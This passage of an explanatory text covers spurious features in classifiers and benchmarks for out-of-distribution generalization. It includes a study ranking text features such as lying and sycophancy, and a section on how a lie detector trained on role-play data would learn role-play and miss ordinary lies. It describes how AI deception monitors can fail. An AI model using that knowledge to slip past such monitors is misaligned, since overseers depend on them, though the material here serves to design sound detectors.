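A feature-strength study from 2026 used the four-cell test to find out which text features classifiers rely on. The researchers defined 37 yes-or-no features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, whether it contains code, and whether it makes false claims. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form all four cells. The researchers trained classifiers on each of these 663 pairs in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

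One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the right features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so a classifier could not infer the label from the topic. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and compared two main kinds of classifier, fine-tuned models and probes. Fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's weights so that it answered X or Y after reading a passage. The probes classified each passage from the model's activations, averaged over the passage.

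The researchers measured each result as the log-odds for one feature over the other, averaged over the two test cells. They then gave each feature a single strength, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the measured result as closely as possible, much as chess ratings work. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 1, the predicted difference would be 5, which means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the answer based on language.

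To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the other pairs.

| | Fine-tuning | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly for a left-out pair | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

A classifier's choice between two correlated features is therefore fairly predictable, even though the training data do not determine it. The language of a passage and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits throughout the passage) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

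One test checked whether the classifier relied on emotional tone or on lying. One passage claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence in it was false, but the fine-tuned classifier labeled it based on its tone.

### Why probes prefer some features

For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how far it moves the average activation. Suppose one feature shifts the activations by a vector a or −a, and the other by b or −b. In training, one class has an average of a + b and the other −a − b, measured from the overall mean. A simple probe scores each passage by how far its activation lies along a + b. A test passage that has the first feature but not the second lies at a − b, so its score is

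(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows the feature with the longer vector, and each feature's strength is the squared length of its vector. Training in the other direction swaps a + b and a − b, which leaves the result unchanged. The researchers found that this calculation described their probes well but not exactly, partly because the combined effect of two features is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

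The fine-tuning results matched the calculation much less closely. Some features that occupy only a few characters, such as a random string planted in the passage, were far stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.63, so a developer cannot reliably predict what a fine-tuned classifier will learn by using a probe that takes little compute.

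Fine-tuned classifiers also responded more than probes to attempts to change which feature they relied on. When the researchers named the intended feature in the prompt during training, most fine-tuned classifiers relied on it more, though they relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named. Probes barely changed, even though their activations came from a model that had read the same instruction. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted the log-odds by 3.7 on average for fine-tuned classifiers and by 0.22 for probes. It reversed 58% of the near-ties between features under fine-tuning, but only one of the 663 contests under probing.

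### Larger models and reversed correlations

The ranking for probes was nearly the same in four other models, including one with 32 billion weights, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. In Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice. Naming the intended feature also worked well for all of them, including lying, though probes again responded less.

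A single strength for each feature cannot explain every result. Fine-tuned models learned mood when the classes were happy, confident passages and sad, hesitant ones, but learned confidence when the classes were sad, confident passages and happy, hesitant ones. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature was learned between sycophancy and hesitancy, and in a few other pairs. This happened almost only under fine-tuning, as the calculation for probes would predict. It was more common when the two features had correlated activations, but the researchers found no rule for when it would happen.

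Training on near-ties was also unstable. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the classifier ended up giving the same answer to almost every passage. In others, retraining on the same data changed which feature it relied on.

An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers checked its designs and spot-checked its results without reviewing the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They are most concerned about the automatic procedure that produced the passages. The results on transitivity and left-out pairs depend on a pattern across hundreds of contests, so they are probably more reliable than the result for any one pair.

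### What this means for a deception detector

Suppose a developer wants to detect when a model lies. The developer has 1,000 lies, all from a model instructed to play a dishonest character, and 1,000 honest answers from ordinary conversations. Role-play and lying always occur together in these data. Role-play affects the style of the whole answer, and lying was one of the weakest features in the study, so the detector may well learn to recognise role-play instead of lying.

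Such a detector would get every held-out example of the same kind right. If it monitored 10,000 ordinary answers containing 100 lies, it would find none of the lies and still be 99% accurate. It would also flag honest answers that involved role-play.

The four-cell test would reveal this, but it needs examples of honest role-play and of lies in ordinary conversation. The first are easy to produce, but the second, which the detector is meant to catch, are much harder to collect.

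The developer could add the honest role-play to the training data and hope that the detector then recognises ordinary lies. The feature-strength study tested this on all 663 pairs by training on three cells and testing on the fourth. It worked in 69% of cases, but failed consistently when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying. When the researchers instead added examples from both missing cells, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data. Collecting a few hundred ordinary lies could therefore be worth a lot of effort.

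These results favour a fine-tuned detector with an explicit description of lying over a probe, especially in a larger model. However, the study's classifiers read passages that another model had written, and a model's activations may differ more when it lies itself than when it reads somebody else's false statement. A small model may also be unaware that a claim is false, which would make the lying feature look weak. The improvement with model size is consistent with this, although it was modest for lying.

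### Choosing a model by its score

A developer can also introduce reliance on a spurious feature after training, when choosing between finished models. Of the two digit models, the colour model scores higher on held-out images of the same kind, 95% against 93%, so a developer who chose by that accuracy would keep it. Tuning a ridge penalty by in-distribution error carries the same risk.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. The paper compares nine methods on seven image datasets, using three such rules. Carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best of the other methods.

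The choice of rule can also prevent researchers from noticing a trade-off. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe a benchmark whose makers tuned every model for in-distribution accuracy, and all the models reached 98–99%. The makers reported no relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they could not have seen one because they had discarded every model with a lower in-distribution score.

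A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a model on a validation set with all four cells, or on data from an environment that resembles the intended use. The developer then needs different images for the final test, because the chosen model will look better on the images used to choose it.

### When the two accuracies rise together

In-distribution accuracy would be a safe guide if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and many studies have found that they do. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. The two accuracies usually fall on a straight line only after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. If the transformed out-of-distribution accuracy is always half the transformed in-distribution accuracy,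 a model with 84% accuracy in-distribution has 69% out-of-distribution, and a model with 97.7% has 84%.

The pattern seems to suggest that spurious features rarely matter in practice. If they often mattered, models that relied on them more would be more accurate in-distribution and less accurate out-of-distribution, so the line relating the two accuracies would slope downwards. In Nastl and Hardt's results on 16 tasks, models with all the features did best in both settings, which also suggests that spurious features rarely matter.

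Teney and colleagues looked for downward slopes in Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 models with a penalty that made the classifiers in each group of 24 respond to different features.

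For nearly all of the ten networks, longer retraining raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy on the new hospital. The effect was small among the standard models, whose accuracies typically varied by only a point or two, and much clearer among the models with the penalty, whose accuracies varied far more.

They argue that earlier studies missed this by comparing too narrow a selection of models. When they plotted only models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks, the downward slopes disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy on data from the new hospital.

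They then tested five more datasets and reported inverse patterns in four. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the axes of the plots.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution or worst group | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts from a different period (172 subjects) | 44–54% | 39–49% | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, last layer only | 87–97% | 52–88% | Clear trade-off |
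| Waterbirds, whole network | 77–95% | 67–85% | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, whole network | 72–78% | 52–72% | Trade-off late in training |
| CivilComments, last layer only | 72–77% | 46–71% | Almost none |
| Yearbook portraits from a different period | 97–100% | 74–86% | Rise together, with a small trade-off at the top |
| Hospital readmissions from a different period | 51–64% | 51–59% | Rise together |

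(The readmission figures measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 50% is chance.) The evidence is therefore mixed even within the four datasets. Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset, built to contain a spurious correlation. But the research abstracts are real, and one clear case is enough to make in-distribution accuracy an unsafe guide for a new task. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common such cases are.

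### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that a benchmark with these upward slopes cannot test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, because it does not contain the kind of change that would make such a feature harmful. They derive the conditions under which a change reveals this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a change as either a reversed or a sufficiently weakened correlation.

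In the earlier example with two noisy measurements of the label, the model with both features had a squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the model with the core feature alone. If the spurious feature in the test environment equals half the label plus the same noise, the error of the model with both features rises to 0.39, which is still lower than 0.5. The spurious relation has to fall to about 35% of its original strength before the two models have equal error. A benchmark that halved the relation would therefore contain a real shift, but the model that relies on the spurious feature would still score better.

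*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on the coloured digits wherever colour had its usual relation to the label, even when the strength of that relation differed. A developer who had no test environment with the relation reversed would have concluded that the methods were robust.

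Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading benchmarks and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, the two standard collections. This may explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that specialised methods rarely beat standard training on them, since avoiding a shortcut gains little if using it doesn't lower the test score. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

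This recommendation could become circular. If researchers accept only datasets in which spurious features do harm, they cannot use those datasets to estimate how often spurious features do harm. Researchers can use a selected or constructed environment to find out what happens when a particular correlation breaks, but they need a sample of realistic environments to estimate how a model will do on average.

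### Failures inside a good average

A benchmark with an upward slope may also contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples in several steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record each one's in-distribution accuracy.
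2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Models | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset | Share |
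|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

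For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all examples and −0.60 over the subset. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would choose a model that did worse than some alternatives on most of its patients.

The check on separate models largely rules out chance as the explanation for the negative correlations. The pattern also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used entirely different types of network. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The subsets found by the search are not simply the hardest examples, because the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

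Spurious features may not explain every subset on which better models score lower. Wrong labels could have the same effect, because a better model more often gives the true answer, which then counts as a mistake. A spurious feature is plausible in the wildlife photographs, since the subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images while the remaining examples looked more like the training data. The X-ray subset had more patients with certain pleural conditions, but this does not identify the feature the models used.

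Vision-language models used without further training had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the same subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because the models' original training data may have included the public datasets, and if it did not, both sets of images were new to the models.

A new test dataset can also contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared several question-answering datasets by how well they revealed known shortcuts. Some out-of-distribution datasets were worse at this than an ordinary in-distribution test, partly because they contained the same shortcuts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for estimating out-of-distribution accuracy without labels also fail when the groups in the data have a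 strong spurious correlation.

### What a passed test establishes

Suppose a developer recolours 300 digits and none of the model's answers change. If the true rate of changed answers were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that recolouring changes fewer than 1% of answers. This conclusion applies only to similar digits and the colours tested. A colour outside the test, such as green, could still affect a network trained only on red and blue digits.

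The result also does not show what the model uses instead of colour. If everyone who supplied zeros wrote them with a thick pen, recolouring the images would leave the thick strokes in place. A model that used only stroke thickness would get all four combinations of shape and colour right and have a worst-group accuracy of 100%. To detect this, somebody has to think of stroke thickness and find or make some thin zeros.

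Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. Testing the features two at a time takes only 190 tests of four combinations each, but this can miss a rule that involves three features, such as "go by the colour unless there is a halo and the strokes are thick". It also can't detect reliance on a twenty-first feature that nobody thought to vary. A labelled sample from where people will use the model may reveal that reliance, but only if the feature no longer matches the label there.
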